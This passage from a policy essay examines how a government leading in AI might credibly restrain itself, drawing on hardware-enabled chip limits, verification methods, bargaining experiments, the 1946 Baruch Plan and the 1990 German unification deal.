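Weapons raise the same problem when a leader can build unlocked replacements. A machine that punished a first strike could also punish the building of unrestricted systems, but it would first have to detect them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by MIRI researchers, lists 28 ways governments might check for forbidden research, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. Inspectors would have to examine ongoing research as well as finished systems, and the leader might see that as an opportunity for spying.

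### Limits built into chips

A leader could limit the hardware that runs an AI system instead of training the system to obey. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also burn out the AI chip.

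The second processor could issue signed statements about the chip's work without revealing the details, for example that nobody had used the chip to train a model above a certain size. It could also block work that broke the rules.

Two chip settings might bind a leader to its promise. With a binding commitment, the chip's owner accepts certain rules for a fixed term and cannot remove them until it ends. If the owner always renews well before the deadline, a failure to renew gives everyone a warning. With an operating licence, the chip runs only while it has an unexpired permit, which several governments might have to sign. Petrie and colleagues prefer expiring licences to a remote "stop" signal because the chip's owner could block the signal.

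If licences lasted three months, a leader that broke its promise just after a renewal would have nearly three months of computing left, perhaps enough to defeat its rival. Shorter licences would reduce this time but give the other signatories more chances to extract concessions.

The leader could escape the limits by making chips without the enclosures. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave any such agreement. The leader might also divide a large AI system into smaller parts so that no group of chips ran all of it, although this would probably make the system less capable. Finally, a chip cannot detect how people will use its output. For example, looking for flaws in software involves the same computation whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

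Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly learns to defeat the locks while everyone else's chips remain restricted. That state could gain a large advantage and then refuse to let the others change the rules. A leader with superintelligence would be the most likely to manage this.

In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues expected the strongest protections to take several years to develop, and Patell and Guest repeated that estimate in February 2026. Some chips can already encrypt their work and confirm certain facts about it. A rougher version could combine these chips with seals, cameras and locked rooms, but a rival would have to trust those measures to hold up against the most capable state in the world.

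### Shared control of the most advanced systems

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of reassurance. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader moves ahead but does not threaten other states. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, it gives up much of its lead by holding back or sharing the technology.

The leader could share its best model by placing it on sealed chips that the rival owns. The rival could use the model privately, and the leader could never withdraw it. The rival could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The chips would work well as a benefit given in advance, although their value would fall as the leader built better models.

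A mutual veto would go further, letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to sign licences. Aarne and Petrie compare this to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) without physical attacks. They expect governments to use the veto mostly as leverage to make a leader slow down or share its technology.

The most ambitious version puts all frontier development into one international project. Members would still have to check that nobody was running a separate project and prevent the country hosting the data centres from seizing them.

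Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when states would stay in such agreements. It assumes that two blocs value winning the race about one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance, and that a race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The agreement then holds if the first bloc to break it would have no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection might keep the chance that low before a breakthrough. Afterwards, a leader that broke the agreement might be almost certain to win, so the result does little to reassure a rival.

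Shared control resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's extension of the vote, since it gives the rival power it can still use after its threat has faded. The leader would much rather give a sovereignty guarantee. Aarne and Petrie expect weaker states to push for more than that while they still have military and economic leverage, because they will struggle to get it once they have fallen far behind.

Permanent arrangements are also hard to accept politically. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments will probably want a way out, because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. They are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. But an exit that reassures the leader also makes its rival fear that the leader will use it.

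### What inspectors could check in 2026

Arms inspectors have often been able to measure what a treaty limited. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty told missile types apart by the neutrons the missiles gave off. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

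Most proposals therefore concentrate on computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared work is what its owner claims and checking that there is no undeclared work. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

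The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose employees were loyal or good at lying. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in all six, but they expect that a cheat could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers only large projects, which use thousands of chips for months.

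Cankaya and colleagues have since designed a device that records a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and have the owner produce the matching data in a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Each side can watch the parts of the device that it distrusts, so the sides do not have to agree on a processor they all trust.

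They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would detect the export of results from secret work but would not directly prevent the work. It would also do nothing about data centres unknown to inspectors.

Hidden data centres may be the hardest problem for these designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI located the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. But Epoch looked only for large sites, and it traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. That still leaves between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips with no known owner.

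Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 10,000 powerful chips. A leader with half a million secret chips could spread them over slightly more than fifty sites below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because only a few companies can make them and their essential components. But if dangerous AI comes to need less computing, a smaller hidden stock would be enough.

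### Which devices would still bind

| Device | After a decisive advantage | What the leader gives up | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment up front | The rival keeps what it has received, but this does not protect its government | Money or goods | Usable now |
| Payment in phases | Works only while the rival can still do harm | Money, spread over time | Usable now |
| Escrow | Works if the deposit is large enough and out of the leader's reach | Control of valuable assets | Possible now, almost without precedent |
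| Chips kept abroad | Works until the leader can seize or replace them | Secure possession of its computing | Possible now |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | Could work if the leader has no other means of attack | Much of its offensive power | Speculative |
| Automatic loss of assets | Could work if the leader cannot disable or replace the system | Full control of its own infrastructure | Speculative |
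| Sovereignty in specifications | Weak, because the leader can retrain its systems | Little | Text usable now, reliable obedience unsolved |
| Limits built into chips | Could work until the leader makes unrestricted chips or breaks the locks | Freedom to use its computing as it likes | Strong versions probably years away |
| Shared control | Could work if the rival can use its share without the leader's consent | Much of the advantage it sought | Strong versions probably years away |

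Devices that require little sacrifice from the leader mostly bind it while it is still vulnerable, and those that might bind it later require it to give up some of its dominance. Combining devices could help, since the leader would find it harder to steal back a deposit, retrain its AI and evade inspectors all at once. But a superintelligent system might help it do all three, and nobody can test the combination against such a system beforehand.

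The leader would also have to start work on the stronger devices years before the breakthrough, even though it makes its offer only afterward. Making its promise more believable would reduce the risk of a preventive attack but weaken the threat of punishment.

The rival's support for these devices would therefore depend on the price it expected. A rival that expected only the minimum payment of 15 would lose from the bid, so it might refuse to help design an escrow arrangement or inspect the leader's chips. A rival that expected the midpoint price of 67.5 would want the escrow and the inspections in place as soon as possible.

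## Experiments on refusing payments and trusting promises

The rival in the worked example accepts any payment that leaves it slightly better off than punishing the leader. But in experiments, many people give up money to punish someone who has treated them unfairly, and some become angrier when offered more.

### Turning down money to punish

Economists usually study such refusals with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

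Karagözoğlu and Urhan review several decades of these experiments in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (2016). Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first in 1982. Proposers offered substantial amounts, and responders generally refused low offers. Responders who refused gave up money to punish the proposer, as a rival would if it retaliated instead of taking the leader's money.

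Much of the proposers' generosity seems to come from fear of a refusal. In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with a version in which the responder has to take whatever the proposer gives. With $5 to divide, 65 per cent of proposers offered at least half in the ultimatum game. When the responder had no say, 21 per cent did so and 36 per cent gave nothing. A leader that feared a refusal would have reason to offer its rival more than the minimum.

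#### Larger sums

Refusing $1 out of $10 in an ultimatum game is a cheap way to express annoyance. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues tested whether people would still refuse when it cost them a lot. In eight villages in India, 458 people each played once, for sums of up to 20,000 rupees. That was about 1,600 hours' pay, the largest sum in real terms that anyone had used in the game.

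Proposers rarely make very low offers, so the experimenters explained to them why a low offer made sense. Nearly nine in ten then offered less than 30 per cent. The table gives the results for players who started with no wealth.

| Sum to divide | Hours' pay, roughly | Responders who refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rupees | 1.6 | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 | 0% |

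Andersen and colleagues recorded one refusal among the 24 responders who played for the top sum. With so few players, the true refusal rate could be as high as one in five. Because the proposers were coached, their offers are a poor guide to what uncoached proposers would do, but the coaching matters less for the refusals.

In an earlier experiment in Slovakia, Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth had people play ten rounds for sums worth 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' pay. Responders refused 26 per cent of offers below half at the lowest sum, 16 per cent at the middle one and 14 per cent at the highest. But the difference appeared only as players gained experience, and beginners behaved much the same whatever the sum. A rival considering an offer after an AI breakthrough would be a beginner. However, the Indian villagers were also beginners, and they refused less often as the sums grew, perhaps because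 their largest sums were so much bigger.

Karagözoğlu and Urhan call the evidence on whether larger sums reduce refusals mixed, since several studies found no effect. One of these compared $10 with $100, which may be too small a difference to matter. In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues analyzed 75 ultimatum experiments and found fewer refusals at higher sums.

#### What refusals would do to the price

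Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan asked 45 people for the lowest offer they would accept. On average, they would accept no less than 20 per cent of sums between $10 and $100, about 17 per cent of an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5 per cent of an imaginary $1 million.

In the worked example, a deal saves the two governments a total of 105. A rival that insisted on a fifth of this would raise its lowest price from 15 to 36, and one that insisted on 10.5 per cent would raise it to 26. The leader would willingly pay either, because it gives up the bid only if the rival can take about 81 per cent. Even if the rival were as likely to refuse as the villagers playing for 20 rupees, a leader that offered 15 would gain about 37 on average by bidding. An ordinary dislike of unfairness would therefore help the rival get a better deal without deterring the leader.

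This holds if the leader loses only 20 when the gamble fails, as in the example. If a refusal meant nuclear war, even a small chance of one could be enough to stop the leader.

Straub and Murnighan also found that people accept less when they don't know how much there is to share. Of the 45 participants, 11 would accept a single cent when they knew the sum was $10, and 29 would when they didn't know the sum. A rival would find it hard to measure what an AI breakthrough was worth, so the leader could make a stingy offer look generous by understating its gains. But the rival might also greatly overestimate those gains and take a reasonable offer as an insult.

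A government that had just won a race for AI might also offer too little because it felt it had earned the prize. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to people who had done well in a quiz, those people offered less than proposers chosen at random, whether they were dividing $10 or $100.

#### Poker players who could have made a deal

Players in poker tournaments sometimes bargain over much more money than experimenters can usually afford. David Goldreich and Łukasz Pomorski studied 1,246 online tournaments from 2007, with an average prize pool of around $80,000. Once nine or fewer players remained, any of them could propose dividing the prize money instead of playing on.

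Somebody proposed a deal in 65 per cent of the tournaments, but the players reached agreement in fewer than half of these. The size of the prize pool made little difference. Two governments would have a stronger reason to settle, because they could face a war if they failed to agree, whereas the players just carried on with the game. Still, the result suggests that people may not make a deal just because one is available.

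### Offers that increase opposition

The responder in an ultimatum game wants more money, but some people object to taking any money for giving up something they consider sacred. Psychologists call such commitments "sacred values". The participants in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

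The researchers asked each group about compromises it opposed, such as giving up land, sovereignty over East Jerusalem or the right of refugees to return. The researchers used the term moral absolutists for participants who said they would reject a compromise no matter how much it benefited their people. Absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

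Each participant then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random:

- The basic deal asked only for the compromise, in exchange for peace.
- The second version added a material benefit. Palestinian families might receive $1,000 a year for ten years, for instance, or the United States might pay Israel $1 billion a year for a century.
- The third version added a symbolic concession instead, in which the other side gave up something that it held sacred itself.

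The material benefit made participants who were not absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In two of the experiments the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of violence, and this backfired too. A leader that offered its rival money and a security guarantee would be offering both kinds of benefit.

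Symbolic concessions worked better. When the deal included a symbolic concession from Israel, the odds that a Palestinian absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by about three-quarters when Palestinians made such a concession, although the evidence on the settlers' average support for violence was statistically weaker.

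These concessions cost no money, but they would be hard for a leader to make. In one deal the Palestinians had to give up the right of return, and in another Israel had to renounce what many Israelis regard as a sacred right to the West Bank. If American voters held their country's moral leadership sacred, a president might find it easier to send China money than to apologise to it.

#### Iran's nuclear programme

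In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) looked for the same reaction to a modern technology. They recruited 1,418 Iranians online for an experiment about nuclear energy and 579 for one about nuclear weapons. More than four in five were men, and in each group about three-quarters or more had a university degree. Fourteen per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second said that Iran should not give up the programme, no matter how great the benefits of doing so.

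In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would give up their programmes and hand over their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third threatened Iran with further sanctions if it refused. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of the money and the threat, so they analysed the two versions together.

Among those who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either a payment or a warning to the deal reduced their approval and increased the anger they expected other Iranians to feel. Other participants reacted similarly to every version. This suggests that if the leader paired an offer of payment with a warning about the consequences of refusing, the warning could backfire as well as the payment.

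The researchers found no such backfire for nuclear weapons. They suggest that Iranians linked nuclear energy more closely with sovereignty, and participants did rate energy higher than weapons as a religious duty and as necessary for Iran to be treated with respect. But only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the programme sacred, or about 25 for each version of the deal, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The difference between the two experiments was also not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that offers can backfire than that people treat energy and weapons differently.

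The minority who held the programme sacred tended to be closer to the regime and more religious, and they were more common inside Iran than abroad. The average citizen's view of a payment matters less if the people deciding on a rival's retaliation come disproportionately from such a minority.

The Iranian case also shows that a value can become sacred quickly. The nuclear programme was recent, unlike the ancient disputes over Jerusalem, and Iran's government had repeatedly called it an inalienable right. A rival that wanted to commit itself to refusing a leader's payment could use similar language about its sovereignty or its duty to retaliate. If its citizens believed this, a payment might make them more eager to punish the leader, and the threat of punishment would regain much of its force.

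### When players can talk after someone cheats

In renegotiation theory, a threat to punish becomes weaker if the two sides can talk again before the punishment. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a game in which this prediction was as stark as possible.

Two players act as firms that set a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. If both choose high in the first period, each earns 60. A player who cheats by choosing medium while the other chooses high earns 114, and the victim loses 24. In the second period, each earns 120 if both choose high, 90 if both choose medium and 30 if both choose low.

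Two honest players can each earn 180 over the whole game. Only the harshest punishment, low prices in the second period, leaves a cheat with less than that: 114 plus 30, or 144. A cheat earns 204 if the players switch only to medium prices, and 234 if the victim forgives everything.

That punishment would also cut the victim's second-period earnings from 120 to 30. So if the players can talk between periods, the theory predicts no cooperation in the first period.

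Cooper and Kühn found the opposite. Without communication, players soon settled on low prices in the first period. When they could chat freely before the game, cooperation rose, then declined, and eventually recovered. When they could also chat between the two periods, cooperation was even more common and never declined.

The messages help to explain this. Players tried to avoid punishing each other after someone had cheated, and sometimes succeeded. Cheats lost less money than in any other version of the experiment with communication. But the victims also used the second chat to scold the cheats, often and enthusiastically. The scolding seems to have bothered the cheats enough to make up for the weaker financial punishment.

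Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, also used a two-stage game and got a result closer to the theory. Messages sent before the game increased cooperation when the players could not talk again, but the effect was significantly smaller when they could talk between the stages. In their 2011 working paper, they had made the stronger claim that early messages had a significant impact only when the players could not talk later.

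The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Andersson and Wengström measured how much early messages mattered, while in Cooper and Kühn's experiment the overall amount of cooperation contradicted the theory. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that people take a threat less seriously when they expect to discuss it later, though in Cooper and Kühn's experiment something else took the threat's place.

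Scolding would be a poor substitute for financial punishment against a state seeking dominance. A player who has cheated a stranger out of some money may feel ashamed when the stranger complains, but a government bidding for control of the world would have expected complaints and gone ahead anyway. If scolding has little effect on such a government, only the weaker financial punishment is left to deter it, which would make the bid more attractive. The leader could also pay for forgiveness, which the cheats in Cooper and Kühn's experiment could not do.

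#### Threats that were too mild

Cooper and Kühn's experiment also shows that people can easily make ineffective threats. In one version, players could threaten each other only by choosing from a limited set of messages. Cooperation collapsed because players threatened punishments too mild to make cheating unprofitable.

More players made threats that were harsh enough when they could chat freely before the game. Sending such a threat lowered a player's estimated probability of cheating by 40 per cent, and receiving one lowered it by 26 per cent. These estimates may exaggerate the effect, because players chose their own messages and those who made clear threats may already have been more cooperative.

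A rival could make the same mistake as the players with limited messages. Threatening sanctions that would cost the leader 50 won't deter a bid worth 100, even if the leader is certain that the rival will impose them and refuse any offer. Vague official warnings may leave both governments unsure whether the punishment would be large enough, and private talks might make this clearer.

### Whether people believed promises

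The same chats contained promises as well as threats. Cooper and Kühn estimate that players who promised to be trustworthy were 19 per cent less likely to cheat. They gained little from promising, because the players who received the promises cheated no less than before.

Players may have kept their promises out of self-interest rather than honesty. Cooper and Kühn found that players who made explicit promises would have faced enough punishment for cheating to make it unprofitable. A leader that no longer feared punishment would lack this reason to keep its word, which is the commitment problem. The two players were also equals, with the same choices and payoffs, so a dominant state's promises may have even less effect than the modest one found in this game.

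Ginges and colleagues found that a deal can become more acceptable without becoming more believable. Symbolic concessions reduced anger among Israelis and Palestinians but did not seem to raise their confidence that the two sides would carry out the deal peacefully and successfully. An apology from the leader might persuade a rival's citizens to stop demanding revenge while leaving them convinced that the leader would cheat.

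Distrust did not explain the anger in Iran, either. Dehghani and colleagues asked participants whether they thought each deal was meant to mislead Iranians, and controlling for their answers did not change the results. A leader could therefore face both distrust and anger at once. An escrow arrangement might convince a suspicious rival that the money would arrive, but it would not make the offer less insulting.

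### From players to governments

Most of these people were deciding for themselves, and those who refused an unfair offer lost their own money. An official who refuses one from a foreign state mostly loses other people's money, which could make officials more willing to punish. But they might also be more cautious than a player in a game, since retaliating against a much stronger state could get them killed.

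The Israeli and Palestinian participants are more useful here than the usual volunteers, because the disputes they were asked to judge affected their own homes and safety. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast this random surveying of the public with the common practice of relying on American college students who volunteer. But the deals were imaginary. People can express outrage in a survey without giving anything up, and someone who rejects a hypothetical $1,000 a year might accept real money.

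Public opinion can keep a government from accepting a payment that its leaders would privately take. Ginges and colleagues point to the Palestinian election of 2006, in which Hamas won 44 per cent of the vote to Fatah's 41 per cent and took a clear majority of the seats. When elections are that close, a payment that angers a few per cent of voters could bring down the government that accepts it. A government that does not hold competitive elections would be freer to make a deal.

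Some politicians talk about sacred values much as the survey participants did. In an interview in June 2006, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader and government spokesman, said that Israel should apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948 before the two sides discussed negotiations over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

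But politicians have a reason to talk this way even if they don't mean it, because a negotiator who seems unable to accept money may get a better offer. Governments' later actions are a better test. In 2015, five years after Dehghani's study, Iran accepted limits on a nuclear programme that its leaders had called an inalienable right, in return for relief from sanctions. The deal still let Iran enrich uranium, so the government never had to give up the right itself.

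## Two offers by powers that were ahead: the Baruch Plan of 1946 and German unification in 1990

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put the technology under international control if nobody else built bombs. In 1990 West Germany paid the Soviet Union to accept German unification and take its army home. The Soviet Union, the weaker side both times, refused the first offer and accepted the second.

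### The American monopoly

The American lead in 1946 was impressive but narrow. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, reports that in 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The United States was also sending its soldiers home, and those who remained could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion. The Soviet Union could therefore still do great harm with an ordinary army.

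The bomb did not give the United States much diplomatic leverage either. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began as a hardliner but came to favour cooperation when he realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb but not a decisive strategic advantage, because it could not get its way or count on staying ahead.

American officials disagreed about how long the United States would stay ahead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. People in wartime Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Officials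 who believed the Soviets were that far behind saw little reason to trade the monopoly away.

### What Baruch offered, and in what order

In March 1946 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium, run every plant that could help make a bomb, and supply countries with material for power stations.

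The authority would also spread its plants around the world in a "strategic balance". If the system broke down, each side would have plants on its own territory, so no country would be left far behind. This form of power-sharing resembles Kokotajlo's idea of placing each side's data centres where the other can reach them.

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch presented a tougher version of the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered other countries research reactors, radioactive tracers and some atomic power. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only 12 months. Baruch meant this as a warning,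 but for a Soviet government that distrusted the United States, being able to seize such a plant would have been insurance.

The difficulty was that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them only after an adequate system of control was working. Baruch said a country needed "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon. He also wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them.

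The Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its uranium as a first step, while the Americans would give up little in the early stages. The Americans could therefore learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a "hidden U.S. veto".

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the United States didn't know how far Soviet science had progressed or what uranium and thorium the Soviets had. He said Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

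Still, the United States had reason to scrap its bombs last. Without them, it would have faced a larger Soviet army and had no way to find a secret Soviet bomb project. Bush's plan of November 1945 also put the bombs last, but it began with the exchange of scientific information, so the Soviets would have received something at the start.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse sequence, with disarmament first. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

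The Americans would not disarm that early. Baruch objected mostly to the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe think was probably worthless anyway, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war.

The Soviet position did shift a little in November, when the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international inspection and Stalin approved. The historian David Holloway, who examines their cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, warns against reading too much into them. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that whether or not he wanted a deal.

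In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Diplomats kept up a token debate into 1948, but OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

### Would better terms have worked?

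Some writers blame Baruch for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Los Alamos National Laboratory writes that the earlier version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. If that version was a serious offer, Baruch may have turned it into one that Moscow was bound to refuse.

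Other historians think Stalin would have refused any offer. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on Campbell Craig, Sergey Radchenko, Vladislav Zubok and Holloway to portray him as committed by August 1945 to building a bomb, apparently unafraid of an arms race and unwilling to accept foreign inspectors in his country. Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

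Gromyko came to the same conclusion forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The second remark suggests that Stalin refused partly because of a commitment problem. If he never believed the United States would reach the last stage, a different order of steps could have removed one of his reasons for refusing.

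It would have left the other obstacles in place. Stalin had launched his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he would probably have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his state's existence. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", and the evidence mostly supports them, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Nobody tried an early offer, although the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating before it was ready.

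The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, although Bush and Conant had estimated almost exactly that interval. The United States had gained no lasting agreement from its monopoly, and the Soviet Union had caught up without accepting the American offer or punishing the United States.

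### Soviet troops and German money

By early 1990, the Berlin Wall had fallen, East Germany was collapsing, and the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. West Germany was rich and had American support.

But the Soviet Union could still keep its army in East Germany or, at worst, use it. It had an estimated 380,000 troops and 220,000 civilian dependents there, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). It could also refuse to give up the legal rights it held over Germany as a whole as one of the four victors of the Second World War.

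Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow on 10 February and won his agreement in principle to unification. In July the two settled the main terms, which Kohl announced in a statement printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Results of the Kohl-Gorbachev Talks* (1990). A united Germany would be fully sovereign and would choose its own alliance, which Kohl said would be NATO. It would also sign a treaty with the Soviet Union on the withdrawal of Soviet troops.

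Moscow received money while its troops were still in Germany. By 10 November, Germany had given it about $13 billion that year in grants, payments and untied credits, far more than any other Western country had. More than $9 billion of this was for stationing the troops and eventually withdrawing them.

One of Kohl's advisers later told the broadcaster DW that West Germany had offered some of its help without a Soviet demand. In 1990 it delivered food worth more than a billion marks and offered to build housing for returning Soviet soldiers who had nowhere to live. The adviser recalled that Gorbachev had basically already accepted unification at the February meeting, and wondered whether West Germany could have refused if he had asked for 50 or 80 billion then.

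At the exchange rate of late 1990, roughly 1.5 marks to the dollar, $13 billion was about 20 billion marks. If the adviser was thinking in marks, Bonn paid between a quarter and two-fifths of what it might have paid, and some of that was credit. Gorbachev had conceded the main point before he named a price. The adviser's remark is a guess made in hindsight, but if it is right, the price was well below the top of the range that game theory allows.

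### The limits in the treaty

The two German states and the four wartime victors signed the Two Plus Four Treaty in Moscow on 12 September 1990. The text in German History in Documents and Images' *Two-Plus-Four Treaty on Germany* (1990) contains several commitments that protected Soviet interests:

- Germany would cut its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years.
- It reaffirmed that it would not make or possess nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
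- Until Soviet troops had left, which was due by the end of 1994, only German units outside NATO's structures could be based in the former East Germany.
- After that, German units assigned to NATO could move in, but foreign troops and nuclear weapons could not be stationed or deployed there.

The ministers were still arguing about the word "deployed" on the day they signed. They settled its meaning in an agreed minute, according to an official account published by the National Security Archive, an American research group that collects declassified documents.

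Moscow gave up its legal leverage much sooner than its military leverage. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany* (1991) records that the four powers suspended their rights on 1 October 1990, two days before Germany united, although the treaty did not come into force until 15 March 1991. Soviet troops took nearly four years to leave, and the last of them, by then Russian, left in August 1994, a few months before the deadline.

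For those four years, Bonn could withhold the money and housing that Moscow wanted, and Moscow could delay the troop withdrawal that Bonn wanted. This phased payment worked much as the earlier discussion of such payments would lead us to expect.

There were early signs that German generosity had limits. When Gorbachev came to Bonn in November 1990, two months after the treaty was signed, his hosts offered no new money. The Los Angeles Times reported that the mood had changed even more sharply since June 1989, when euphoric crowds mobbed him.

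### Whether Moscow was also promised that NATO would not expand

Gorbachev may also have thought he was getting a promise that NATO would not expand eastward. On 9 February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested to him that NATO's jurisdiction would not move one inch to the east. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and Russian leaders have complained of a broken promise.

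Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, argued in 2009 that the promise not to expand NATO is a myth. In his account, the negotiators discussed East Germany but not NATO membership for other Warsaw Pact countries. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson disagreed in a 2016 article, *Deal or No Deal?*, arguing that American officials repeatedly gave the Soviets informal assurances against expansion and that governments often rely on unwritten assurances.

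The National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion What Gorbachev Heard* (2022) supports Shifrinson's account of what the talks covered. According to it, Western officials explicitly discussed Central and Eastern Europe in the days before Kohl met Gorbachev, and Gorbachev's agreement in principle depended on NATO not expanding eastward.

The historian Mary Sarotte takes a position between the two in *Not One Inch* (2021). She accepts that Western leaders raised the idea, but stresses that Gorbachev never secured it in writing and then signed a treaty that allowed NATO into eastern Germany.

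Much of this dispute is over what counts as a promise. The signed treaty restricts foreign troops in eastern Germany but does not limit NATO membership for any other country, and it confirms Germany's own right to join alliances. Whatever Gorbachev heard in February, he did not obtain a commitment that carried a penalty for breaking it. By the time NATO began to expand, the Soviet Union no longer existed and its army had left Germany.

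Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and they did not prevent NATO's expansion. Stafford and Trager's model seemed to imply that a buy-off might last as long as the weaker side's arsenal, but the German case suggests that an arsenal protects only those promises whose breach would plausibly make a government use it. A rival that kept its missiles after an AI breakthrough might deter an invasion and still be unable to stop the leader from cutting the promised payments or courting the rival's allies.

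The written limits on Germany have held up better. Its armed forces have stayed far below 370,000, and it has no nuclear weapons. But Germany had renounced nuclear weapons long before 1990 and had little wish for a large army afterward, so it gave up very little by keeping these promises.

### Why a winner might limit itself

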